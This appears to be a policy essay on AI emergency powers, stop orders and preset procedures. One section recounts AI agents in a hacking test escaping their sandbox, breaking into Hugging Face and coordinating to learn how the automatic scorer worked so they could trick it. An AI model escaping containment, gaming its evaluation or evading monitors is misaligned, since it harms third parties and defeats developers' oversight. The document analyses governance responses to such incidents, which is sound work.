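The choice between acting now and waiting for evidence can be written as a short formula. Suppose officials suspect a threat and expect decisive evidence in *d* days. Let *q* be the chance that the threat is real and *h* the harm per day that intervening would prevent if it is. Intervening costs *c* a day, plus a one-off cost *s* that nobody can recover, such as scrapped products. Acting now is better than waiting if

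*q*·*h*·*d* > *c*·*d* + (1 − *q*)·*s*

The left side is the expected harm prevented before the evidence arrives, and *c*·*d* on the right is the running cost over the same days. The formula multiplies *s* by the chance that the alarm is false because acting early wastes *s* only in that case. If the threat is real, officials will intervene once they have the evidence and incur *s* then.

Suppose *q* = 0.1 and, in millions of dollars, *h* = 100, *c* = 5 and *s* = 40. Acting prevents $10 million a day in expected harm and costs $5 million a day, a net gain of $5 million a day. But it also carries an expected waste of 0.9 × $40 million = $36 million. Acting is therefore better only if the evidence is more than 7.2 days away (36 ÷ 5).

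The answer is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Acting now wins if evidence is more than |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 days away |
| The threat is twice as likely (*q* = 0.2) | 2.1 days away |
| The threat is half as likely (*q* = 0.05) | Never wins |
| The unrecoverable cost is ten times higher (*s* = 400) | 72 days away |
| The unrecoverable cost is ten times lower (*s* = 4) | 0.7 days away |
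| The measure prevents half as much harm (*h* = 50) | Never wins |

In the first days of an incident, hardly anyone can tell whether a threat has a 5% or a 20% chance of being real, yet that difference changes the formula's answer from "never" to about two days. Officials therefore can't leave the decision to the formula. It is more useful for comparing two measures against the same threat, because the chance that the threat is real is then the same for both.

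A stop order usually has a small *s* if the company can switch its product back on. A rule for forty developers may have a large *s*, and it may prevent less harm if its drafters don't know what is causing the harm. In the example, a measure that prevents only half the harm is never worth adopting early.

Now suppose the harm starts at 10 a day and doubles daily. Over *d* days it adds up to 10 × (2*ᵈ* − 1), so with *q* = 0.1 the expected harm from waiting is 2*ᵈ* − 1. At six days that is 63, compared with 66 for acting, so waiting is still better. At seven days it is 127, compared with 71, so acting is better.

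Doubling harm barely moves the turning point, but it makes a wrong guess about when the evidence will arrive far more damaging. If officials expect the evidence in six days and it takes ten, waiting turns out 14 units worse than acting when harm is steady, and 937 units worse when it doubles.

Repeated short delays cause a different problem. Suppose harm is steady and officials expect the evidence in six days. Acting would cost 66 to prevent 60 of expected harm, so they wait. Six days later they have learned nothing, but they expect the evidence in another six, so they wait again for the same reason. After five rounds they have accepted 300 in expected harm to avoid costs of 186. Each decision was reasonable given how long they expected to wait, but every estimate was too short. Officials can guard against this by deciding on the first day the latest date to which they will wait.

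### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, it reported that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had removed the intruder but did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download.

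OpenAI had been measuring how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they exploited a previously unknown flaw in supporting software and got out. OpenAI's August technical report says that staff found evidence of the connection on 20 July, and the company announced it the next day.

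A regulator writing a general rule during those four days would probably have restricted the wrong thing. A restriction on downloadable models, for instance, would have hurt the victim, Hugging Face, without affecting the culprit. Hugging Face had used such a model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack after safety filters on commercial models blocked the work.

The agents' motive took longer to establish. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the solutions to their test. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, corrected this on 26 August. According to Forlini, they found that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 took part in the attack.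 A rule drafted in July might have required developers to keep test answers off outside servers, which would have done little about agents that could already produce them. For a general rule, *d* was therefore about forty days rather than four.

The evidence favours acting sooner when the decision is whether to stop a test. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, and responders linked it to a run of the same hacking test. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service. They took the service offline and added protections, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

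Pausing the test in June would have caused little disruption, since no customer depended on it and staff could have run it again later. In the model, *s* would be close to zero, so even a modest chance of serious harm would justify an immediate halt. The decision was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight, because a hacking test is bound to set off alarms and a team that stopped at every one would never finish. But by 27 June the responders knew that agents were using a shared service in ways nobody had intended, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

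A regulator could not have issued a stop order between 16 and 20 July, because nobody knew who should receive it. It could have asked every laboratory that runs hacking tests to preserve its logs and search them for the traces Hugging Face had found. That would have taken little effort and might have brought the evidence sooner, a possibility the model excludes by treating *d* as fixed. Speed still mattered, because Hugging Face had secured its own systems without reaching the source, and agents were still taking control of machines inside OpenAI on 19 July.

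The political response fits Romano's account of ready-made solutions. The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. Two House members introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to both the break-in and the June suspension (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The press release named only GPT-5.6 Sol, although the research model was mainly responsible. On 6 August, Lieu cited continuing hacks as a reason to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

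The bill may not cover the July incident. It would let the government order a shutdown after certain incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the test environment. Someone drafting the bill in response to the July incident is unlikely to have left this question open.

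The bill is no worse for predating the incident, since its drafters at least did not write it in a panic. Its requirement that large developers be able to shut their models down would be useful whatever caused the next incident. OpenAI needed until 25 July to stop all training and use of the research model, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family.

### The EU's move to postpone its own deadline

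The EU's AI Act is a test case for the argument in which the late change would loosen the rules rather than tighten them. Most of the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, less than nine months before that date, the European Commission proposed postponing them until technical standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline of December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

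The Commission had a reasonable case for its proposal, which was in effect a sunrise clause. A company cannot easily prove that it meets a duty if the standard for measuring it is unfinished. Enforcing the duties on time might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety.

But the European Commission proposed a conditional start date after people had begun to rely on the original one. A company that had hired auditors and redesigned its products for August 2026 would lose its advantage over a rival that had done nothing. If the standards came late, job applicants rejected by a biased hiring system would wait at least another sixteen months for the act's protection. If legislators had made the start date conditional in the original act, companies could have planned for it.

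Political pressure may also have contributed to the Commission's decision. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence behind it, and that groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now feared losing protections they had fought for.

The two professors regard revision as a normal part of good regulation, but this revision came before anyone had to comply with the duties. The Commission had learned that the standards were late, which justified moving a date, but it had learned very little about whether the duties were too strict.

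Poor early evidence was no reason to hold off here either, since there was no live crisis and the Commission could see how far the standards had got. If postponement was right, the Commission should have proposed it earlier, before companies spent the money. Companies also learn from a late reprieve that deadlines can be postponed, so fewer will prepare for the next one, and their lack of preparation will then become the argument for another delay. The proposal's fixed outer dates were a sensible guard against this, provided legislators do not postpone those too.

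### When a rule should wait and an order should not

A regulator should put off a general rule, but go ahead with a narrow stop order, when four conditions hold:

1. Investigators do not yet understand the cause well enough to say what a rule should require.
2. The rule would force many people with no part in the incident to change course, at a cost they could not recover.
3. The regulator can identify who is running the dangerous system and has the power to stop it. The order covers only the dangerous use, is easy to reverse, and states what the company must show before restarting.
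4. The regulator has announced a date by which it will decide about the rule, even if the evidence is still incomplete.

These conditions should apply to loosening rules as well as tightening them. A regulator that has just shut down a popular product will come under pressure to relax the standard that led to the shutdown, and it will know no more about what caused the problem than if it were tightening the standard.

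If the regulator cannot stop the system, postponing the rule leaves the danger in place. Suppose the altered drug doses in the hospital example came from a weakness that all forty developers' agents share. Stopping one company would protect only its own customers, so the regulator would need a rule that covers all forty. It should choose the simplest rule that contains the danger, such as requiring a pharmacist to approve every order, and let it expire after sixty days unless better evidence justifies renewing it.

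The decision date should come sooner when the harm can spread quickly. If agents can pass an attack method to one another within hours, the date should be days away rather than weeks, because the regulator can't risk being even a few days off in its estimate of when the evidence will arrive. An error of that size is acceptable when a fault affects a steady number of hospitals.

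## Arguments for and against preset emergency procedures

A regulator makes a promise when it postpones a rule and sets a date for deciding on it, or when it publishes what a company must show before restarting a product. When the time comes, breaking the promise may look like the better choice. Preset emergency procedures are meant to make such promises believable while still letting officials act in a real crisis. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to central banks, and constitutional lawyers debated it more urgently after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

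### Why an authority might tie its own hands

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that an authority that always picks the best option available at the moment can do worse than one bound by a rule. This can happen even if the authority is well informed, wants what the public wants and looks far ahead, because people can predict what it will do.

Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for dams there. If families believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood. So they build on the flood plain anyway, and the government pays for the dams because that is the right decision once the houses are there.

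Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if the government always allowed copying, firms would develop few new drugs. Kydland and Prescott also applied the argument to inflation. A central bank can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expected. Workers and firms know this and build the extra inflation into wages, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no more jobs than before.

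The argument holds only if people must make choices now that depend on what they expect the authority to do later, and the authority will want something different once they have chosen. Both conditions can hold for AI. A hospital deciding whether to rely on an AI agent has to guess whether officials will withdraw it abruptly after the first alarming report. The developer may guess that officials won't dare to withdraw a product that hundreds of hospitals depend on, and so spend less on safeguards. A regulator can face both problems at once, and a vague promise to act proportionately wouldn't solve either.

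### A rule with a costly exit

Unexpected events make a rigid rule inadequate. Flood and Isard (1988) argued in *Monetary Policy Strategies* that a central bank can learn a good response to recurring events and write it down, but can't do so for rare ones such as wars and market panics. They proposed that the bank follow a simple rule that anyone can check, and override it only in abnormal conditions and with some penalty, such as a hostile public hearing. If the penalty is harsh enough but not too harsh, the bank will override the rule only for large shocks.

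Their model also shows when a rigid rule beats full discretion. Let *k* be the size of the bank's temptation to surprise the public, *V* the variance of the shocks (a measure of how large they tend to be), and *a* the weight on stable prices compared with stable output. If the bank controls inflation exactly, the expected losses are:

- Rigid rule: *k*² + *V*
- Full discretion: *k*²(1 + *a*)/*a* + *V*·*a*/(1 + *a*)

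Discretion makes temptation more harmful, because people expect the bank to give in to it, but it makes shocks less harmful, because the bank can respond to them. If *a* is 1, the rule is better as long as *V* is below 2*k*². A rule with an override beats both for some values, but a rigid rule is still best if the temptation is strong enough or the shocks are small enough.

In Flood and Isard's scheme, the bank incurs a loss whenever it overrides the rule. In Lohmann's 1992 model, whose reasoning she explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003), nobody incurs such a loss. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and keeps the power to override or dismiss the banker, though using it would do the government political harm. In ordinary times, the government tolerates the banker's strictness to avoid that harm. In an extreme shock, it would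 be willing to step in, so the banker gives way just far enough to prevent that. An emergency power can therefore affect what people do even if officials never use it, so the number of times they have used it is a poor measure of its influence.

The political penalty depends on who is watching. From 1973 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a yearly target for the money supply and regularly missed it. According to Lohmann, its reputation survived because it explained each miss to specialists who could tell a good excuse from a bad one. Voters can punish a government more severely, but few follow monetary policy closely enough to make that distinction. This is a good argument for making officials publish their reasons when they invoke an emergency clause, since outside experts need those reasons to judge whether the decision was justified.

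An escape clause can also work worse than a rule without one. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, modelled governments that fix their exchange rate but may devalue under stress. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages to cover the price rises they expect. If the government then holds the rate, firms must pay those wages without the higher prices, so they cut jobs. This makes devaluing more tempting, which makes the workers' expectation look reasonable. The same clause, with the same penalty for the government, can produce either a stable currency or a long period of high unemployment without a devaluation. Obstfeld thought this had probably happened in Italy, where unemployment in 1989 was 12.0%, against 9.6% across the European Community, though Italy's large public debt may also have been to blame.

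Obstfeld adds that the policymaker must personally bear a cost for using the clause. A cost that falls only on the public will not align officials' choices with what society would have wanted beforehand. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 illustrates the problem, because most of its documented costs fell on the company and its users.

### A worked comparison

In an example with invented numbers, 95% of periods are ordinary and 5% are crises. A rigid rule works well in ordinary periods but is disastrous in a crisis. Discretion is equally harmful in both, because people never know what officials will do. With an escape clause, the loss in a crisis is 20 units, all of it from invoking the clause.

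| Arrangement | Loss in an ordinary period | Loss in a crisis | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 1 | 100 | 5.95 |
| Full discretion | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Rule with an escape clause | 1 | 20 | 1.95 |

The last average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20. It assumes that officials invoke the clause only in real crises. Suppose they also invoke it wrongly in a share *f* of ordinary periods. Each false alarm costs 20 instead of 1, so the average becomes

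1.95 + 18.05*f*

This reaches 5, the average under discretion, when *f* is about 17%, so officials could raise a false alarm in one out of six ordinary periods and still do slightly better than with no rule.

That margin is less safe than it looks because it assumes that false alarms do not reduce people's trust in the rule. If growing distrust raised the ordinary loss from 1 to 3, the clause would lose its advantage at about 7%.

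Officials can also fail to invoke the clause in a crisis. If they miss a share *g* of crises, each miss causes a loss of 100 instead of 20, and the average loss rises by 4*g*. Discretion would look better only if they missed more than about three-quarters of all crises. But if an unanswered crisis caused a loss of 1,000, missing about 6% would be enough. People should therefore worry more about false alarms if they expect AI to cause ordinary accidents, and more about delay if they expect catastrophes.

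The example depends most on the assumption that discretion causes a loss of 5 in ordinary periods. If the loss were 2, discretion's average would fall to 2.15, barely above the escape clause's, and a false-alarm rate of just over 1% would make discretion the better option. Nobody has measured this loss for AI. It would include products that companies never launch and safeguards they never build because they can't tell what a regulator will do.

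### Who may declare an emergency, and who may end it

After the September 11 attacks, Ackerman (2004) feared a cycle in which each new attack would bring another round of repressive laws. He wanted a temporary regime that gives the government extra powers, above all to detain suspects, but makes them steadily harder to keep. A president could act alone for a week or two, after which a majority of Congress would have to approve the powers for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman doubted that judges would stop a frightened government, so he relied on a political minority, which would gain a veto as the panic faded. A president who expects to need 80% support later also has a reason to use the powers carefully from the start.

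Some critics thought this conceded too much. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected that Ackerman's plan would let officials detain people without the evidence that criminal law requires, which no number of votes could make just. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrusted all "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" in times of peril. Ackerman answered in *This Is Not a War* (2004) that his aim was to prevent the "permanent and broad-scale destruction of fundamental rights". The dispute depends largely on what officials would do without his plan. It gives them powers they should not have if they would otherwise respect ordinary law, but takes powers away if they would otherwise claim those of a war with no end date.

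Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, would keep emergency powers out of the law. Under his proposal, an official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a disaster may break the law, but must then admit it openly and let the public judge. The public might approve the act, for instance through a law that protects the official from lawsuits, or it might insist on a trial. Gross fears that a law stretched to permit an emergency measure will stay stretched, and Justice Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu* rests on a similar worry. An open breach leaves the law as it was, and Gross argues that officials will think harder before acting if they can't be sure of forgiveness.

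*Secrets and Lies* describes the opposing view, associated with the legal theorist David Dyzenhaus, that Gross underestimates how well a constitution can cope with crises and overestimates how willing a nervous public is to rein officials in. Secrecy makes the problem worse because people cannot judge acts they never hear about. Gross's model also suits actions officials take themselves better than orders they give to a company. If an official admits that an order to withdraw an AI model is illegal, that admission does not settle whether the developer should refuse the order or obey it and risk lawsuits from its customers.

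Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who defend judicial deference in wartime, would leave the executive broad discretion. They think that emergencies vary too much to be governed by rules written in advance, that delay does serious harm, and that elections and public opinion restrain a president more effectively than statutes do. In *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006), Vermeule argues that if politicians are as easily frightened and as partisan as Ackerman believes, they are unlikely to adopt his safeguards or to honour them in an emergency.

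That objection is strong against relying on safeguards alone, but weaker against passing them in a quiet year, when no politician knows which party will hold power in the next emergency. Public opinion also does little to protect people who have no vote, such as the foreign nationals targeted by the June order on Anthropic's models. Posner and Vermeule mainly compare how well officials and judges perform during an emergency. Kydland and Prescott's argument is about the years between emergencies, when people plan around what they expect officials to do. Good judgment during a crisis cannot undo the harm those expectations have already caused.

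Ackerman's rising threshold is the easiest of these proposals to adapt to a regulator. Congress will not vote every two months on whether to keep one AI product switched off, but the standard of proof could rise with the length of the shutdown instead. An agency head might stop a product for a few days on reasonable suspicion, for a month only with a written technical finding, and for longer only with a judge's approval.

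### Crises that nobody foresaw

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says the preparations were of little use against COVID-19 because they did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. AI is at least as hard to predict as pandemics, and Flood and Isard themselves doubted that anyone could write down in advance how to respond to rare events.

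This objection is strong against a procedure that prescribes a remedy, but much weaker against one that settles only who may act, for how long and under what review. The FAA, for example, could ground the 737 MAX under a standing power even though nobody had predicted the fault.

Chatham House's 2026 review of three past crises found that emergencies speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create them. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments worked mainly through central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers within a day, and an independent researcher halted its spread by buying a web domain. No official plan would have included that step, but Britain's new cybersecurity centre coordinated the wider response. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization had no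 power to enforce anything, and countries largely improvised.

Three cases chosen for their variety cannot show how much the existing institutions contributed. The crises also differed in ways that had little to do with preparation, since people understood how a banking panic spreads much better than they understood a new virus. The review is more persuasive on the narrower point that few governments manage to build an institution during an emergency.

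### Triggers that officials stretch or dispute

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a US president declare an emergency but does not define one. On 15 February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted for a wall. His proclamation claimed a "border security and humanitarian crisis" (Weitzman, 2021). The same day, he told reporters, "I didn't need to do this," and said he wanted to build the wall faster. Both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution and they could not reach the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

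A more precise trigger would be harder to apply too broadly but easier to avoid. If a rule applies only to models above a certain training cost, developers can spend just under that amount or find cheaper ways to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that a $100 million threshold in a vetoed California bill would have been out of date within months.

People can also disagree about whether anyone has crossed a preset threshold. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. In June 2026 Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was, so they would also have disagreed about whether it met a trigger worded as "a serious failure of safeguards."

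A procedure can limit the damage by separating the assessment of the evidence from the decision about what to do. A body with no stake in the outcome would report by a fixed hour whether the evidence meets the trigger and how confident it is. The official in charge could still act against that advice, but would have to explain why in writing. This requirement would not stop a determined president, but it would place the kind of burden that Flood and Isard's scheme needs on the person making the decision.

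### Powers that become routine

In November 1979 President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, yet presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency every year since. Gross criticises what he calls the "assumption of separation", the belief that a state can keep its emergency measures apart from its ordinary law. People tolerate harsh measures because they expect them to be temporary and to affect someone else, and both expectations may be wrong.

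The National Emergencies Act favors renewal. A president can extend an emergency with a yearly notice. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end one against his wishes, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep it going. Ackerman's rule would put the burden on those who want an emergency to continue. Once the rule required 80% approval, 21 senators could end an emergency. The 2019 border emergency would have lapsed within weeks because it never had a majority in either house.

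An emergency power can be used often without being abused. US stock exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, and few people now regard those fifteen-minute halts as a threat to anyone's rights. Routine use is more worrying when the power is broad and open-ended, and when the people it harms have no quick way to challenge it. Letting emergency powers expire also has risks. If a power expires before a slow investigation is finished, a dangerous product could return to the market. An agency can reduce that risk by starting the renewal review well before the expiry date.

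### False confidence

A government with a detailed emergency plan may take fewer precautions, and so may the companies it regulates, much as families build on a flood plain when they expect the government to pay for dams. A developer that trusts the regulator to stop any disaster in time has less reason to test carefully. The size of this effect in AI is unknown. It could be small, since a company still loses customers and reputation if officials have to shut down its product.

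The more practical danger is that nobody can carry out the plan. A law may let an agency order a cloud provider to disconnect a model, but the order achieves little if nobody at the agency knows which provider to call. During the WannaCry attack, some British hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. On the London nickel market, the overnight staff did not know what their price controls were for.

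Regular exercises can expose gaps like these. They should include a night or weekend test with the usual decision-maker unreachable. But an exercise can mislead if the people who wrote the plan choose the scenario.

### Building capacity before choosing rules

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should mostly avoid restrictive AI rules for now and prepare to write good ones later. They reason from four assumptions:

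1. AI may transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, and may do so within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what abilities, benefits or dangers such systems will have.
3. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the skills to oversee it.

Waiting for certainty would leave no time to prepare, but detailed rules written today would probably address the wrong problems. Winter and Bullock call for developers to report safety information to the government, along with protection for employees who disclose dangers, more government testing and many more specialists. They also favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. They would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this preparation, because they think even a 5% chance of helping would justify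 it.

That last step would justify nearly any programme with some chance of helping, so it doesn't help a government decide which to fund first. The case for hiring is stronger than the arithmetic suggests, because an agency with competent testers could have examined the June bypass quickly, whether it turned out to be trivial or serious.

Winter and Bullock deliberately do not ask for wider emergency powers. They wrote in April 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and thought the government appeared to be punishing a domestic company with powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. Two months later, the Commerce Department suspended two models under a different existing power. Officials evidently do not need a new statute to act, and leaving emergency authority unchanged lets them improvise with the powers they have. A narrow new power might be safer than the old broad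 ones, but only if Congress also barred officials from using the old ones for the same purpose.

Critics say that regulators who are given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse these powers. He and Winter reply that staff to run tests and protection for whistleblowers are hard to turn against the public, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. This answers the objection for most of the measures they propose. It is less convincing for reporting duties, because a government that knows more about a company also knows better where to apply pressure.

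Keeping options open also makes it harder for a regulator to commit to its rules. A regulator that can update its definitions quickly can correct its mistakes, but it can also surprise companies that relied on the old wording. Winter and Bullock accept some loss of commitment in return for flexibility. A government could reduce that loss by promising notice before it changes a definition, with an exception for emergencies that has its own trigger and time limit.

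### Planning by capability instead of forecast

Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to decide what to build first. Most government planning ranks dangers by how likely and how harmful they are. Their method leaves likelihood out and asks which abilities a government would need across many different crises. It has four steps:

1. Planners write scenarios for four kinds of threat: loss of control over an AI system, seizure of power, biological attack and cyberattack. To spread the scenarios out, they vary three features of each threat, such as whether someone intended the harm.
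2. They list capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.
3. They judge each capability against each scenario. They ask whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also score how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.
4. They apply a decision rule. A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might pay only for protection against the worst cases.

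In a small pilot, all but one of the capabilities would have needed preparation before the crisis. Some scenarios involving loss of control required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that lacked one of them might fail altogether. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But under a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing a model already in use ranked first with 32%.

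The pilot is too small to base a budget on. It covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and no capability had more than two ratings, all from the research team. The raters also assumed a generally competent government, so the ratings don't show what a particular country can do. Mengesha and colleagues treat the results as tentative for such reasons. They suggest that a government could act before settling how much risk to accept, since most of the decision rules gave similar rankings. But the rankings are similar partly because they wrote every rule to require that a capability be at least moderately effective.

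The results also depend on which scenarios planners choose, even though the method avoids forecasts. An earlier US exercise used fifteen national planning scenarios, twelve of them about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was weighted toward terrorism too. If planners give every scenario equal weight, the number they write about each danger acts as a hidden forecast. They can't remove this bias, but they can make it visible by publishing the scenarios.

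The method covers what a government should be able to do but not when it should do it, so it can't replace a trigger or a time limit. Its most practical advice is to choose a lead agency for each kind of crisis and check that agency's contacts with developers and allied regulators. That would cost little and make sense even if a larger study overturned every ranking in the pilot.

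## Emergency procedures for AI: existing law, bills and company practice

Very few AI laws let anyone order a running system to stop. Perez compared forty laws, technical standards, international commitments and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the requirements in the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older South Korean act apply to a system while it is running. The other four cut off a service or a licence to use one. None of the seven fully sets out how companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may restart.

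The count depends partly on how the entries are grouped. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all deal with one narrow problem. If they are treated as a single entry, the count is seven out of twenty-eight.

### How harmful systems have stopped so far

Perez took the incidents for his study of how often anyone stops a harmful system from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. His two coding models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, worked without seeing each other's answers, and he settled their disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand. He left out 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Something stopped the system in 241 of the remaining 1,213:

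| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government or agency order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

In 340 of the other 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible only in principle. Perez judged that in 506 of these, the technology to stop the system existed and only the legal authority to use it or require its use was missing. In the other 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology.

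The pattern reverses for AI agents, the systems that acted over many steps with little supervision. The technology to stop them was missing in 30 cases and the legal authority in only five. If this holds, a new power to stop agents would achieve little unless developers also had to build the means of stopping them. But 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so we can learn very little from the record about the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face.

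The two coding models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He also classed deepfakes spread through platforms as a legal gap, which inflates the legal share because no reliable screening for them exists. The database probably misses many systems that someone stopped before they did harm. The ranking in the table is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

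### Duties to report and powers to stop

A law can require a company to report an incident without letting the official who reads the report do anything about it. Perez's account of the main laws shows how often this happens:

| Law | Start date | What the company must do | What officials may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Report serious incidents, within two to fifteen days depending on the harm | Require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
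| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Receive the report |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Receive the report |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | Limit or stop a service on finding a major security threat, and keep the records | Suspend related services, or order a stop if the company refuses to correct the problem |
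| Vietnam's AI law | March 2026 | Fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and notify the authorities | Require suspension or recall |

The two American laws have a sensible definition of what to report. It includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Neither law specifies what the recipient should do next. A California official who learns that a model has escaped its developer's control would have to find another legal basis for stopping the model.

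The European Commission has the strongest power in the table. A company that ignores its demand to withdraw a model faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. Only the people overseeing the system may press it, and no public authority can order them to. The Commission proposed postponing this requirement, along with other duties for high-risk systems.

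China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Providers of human-like AI services must prepare an emergency response plan, but this duty applies to services offered to users, so it probably would not cover a laboratory's internal test.

### Triggers

South Korea's older act has a clear trigger. The head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Most other triggers depend on the company to notice its own violation or judge its own risk.

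American proposals are more precise, and they differ on whether the harm must come first. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, officials could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of four things:

1. A system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
2. Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
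3. The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Anthropic has drafted a rival bill and shown it privately to members of Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model before any harm occurs, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

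Suppose a faulty update to the hospital drug-ordering agent kills fifteen patients. The Kill Switch Act would apply, but Anthropic's draft probably would not, because a faulty update is not one of the three causes it covers. If testers instead find that a public model will reliably help people build a biological weapon, but nobody has yet used it to do so, Anthropic's draft could apply, while officials using the Kill Switch Act would have to wait. A workable law needs triggers that cover both cases.

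Neither bill clearly covers what happened with Fable 5 in June. Rep. Ted Lieu's office presented the Kill Switch Act as an answer to that episode and to models with insufficient guardrails, but a user tricking a model is not obviously a "covered incident", and Amazon's researchers were arguably doing structured testing, which the bill exempts. A lawyer could also argue that the bill doesn't apply because it covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 was three days old. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have needed evidence of an imminent billion-dollar risk, and they have not published any.

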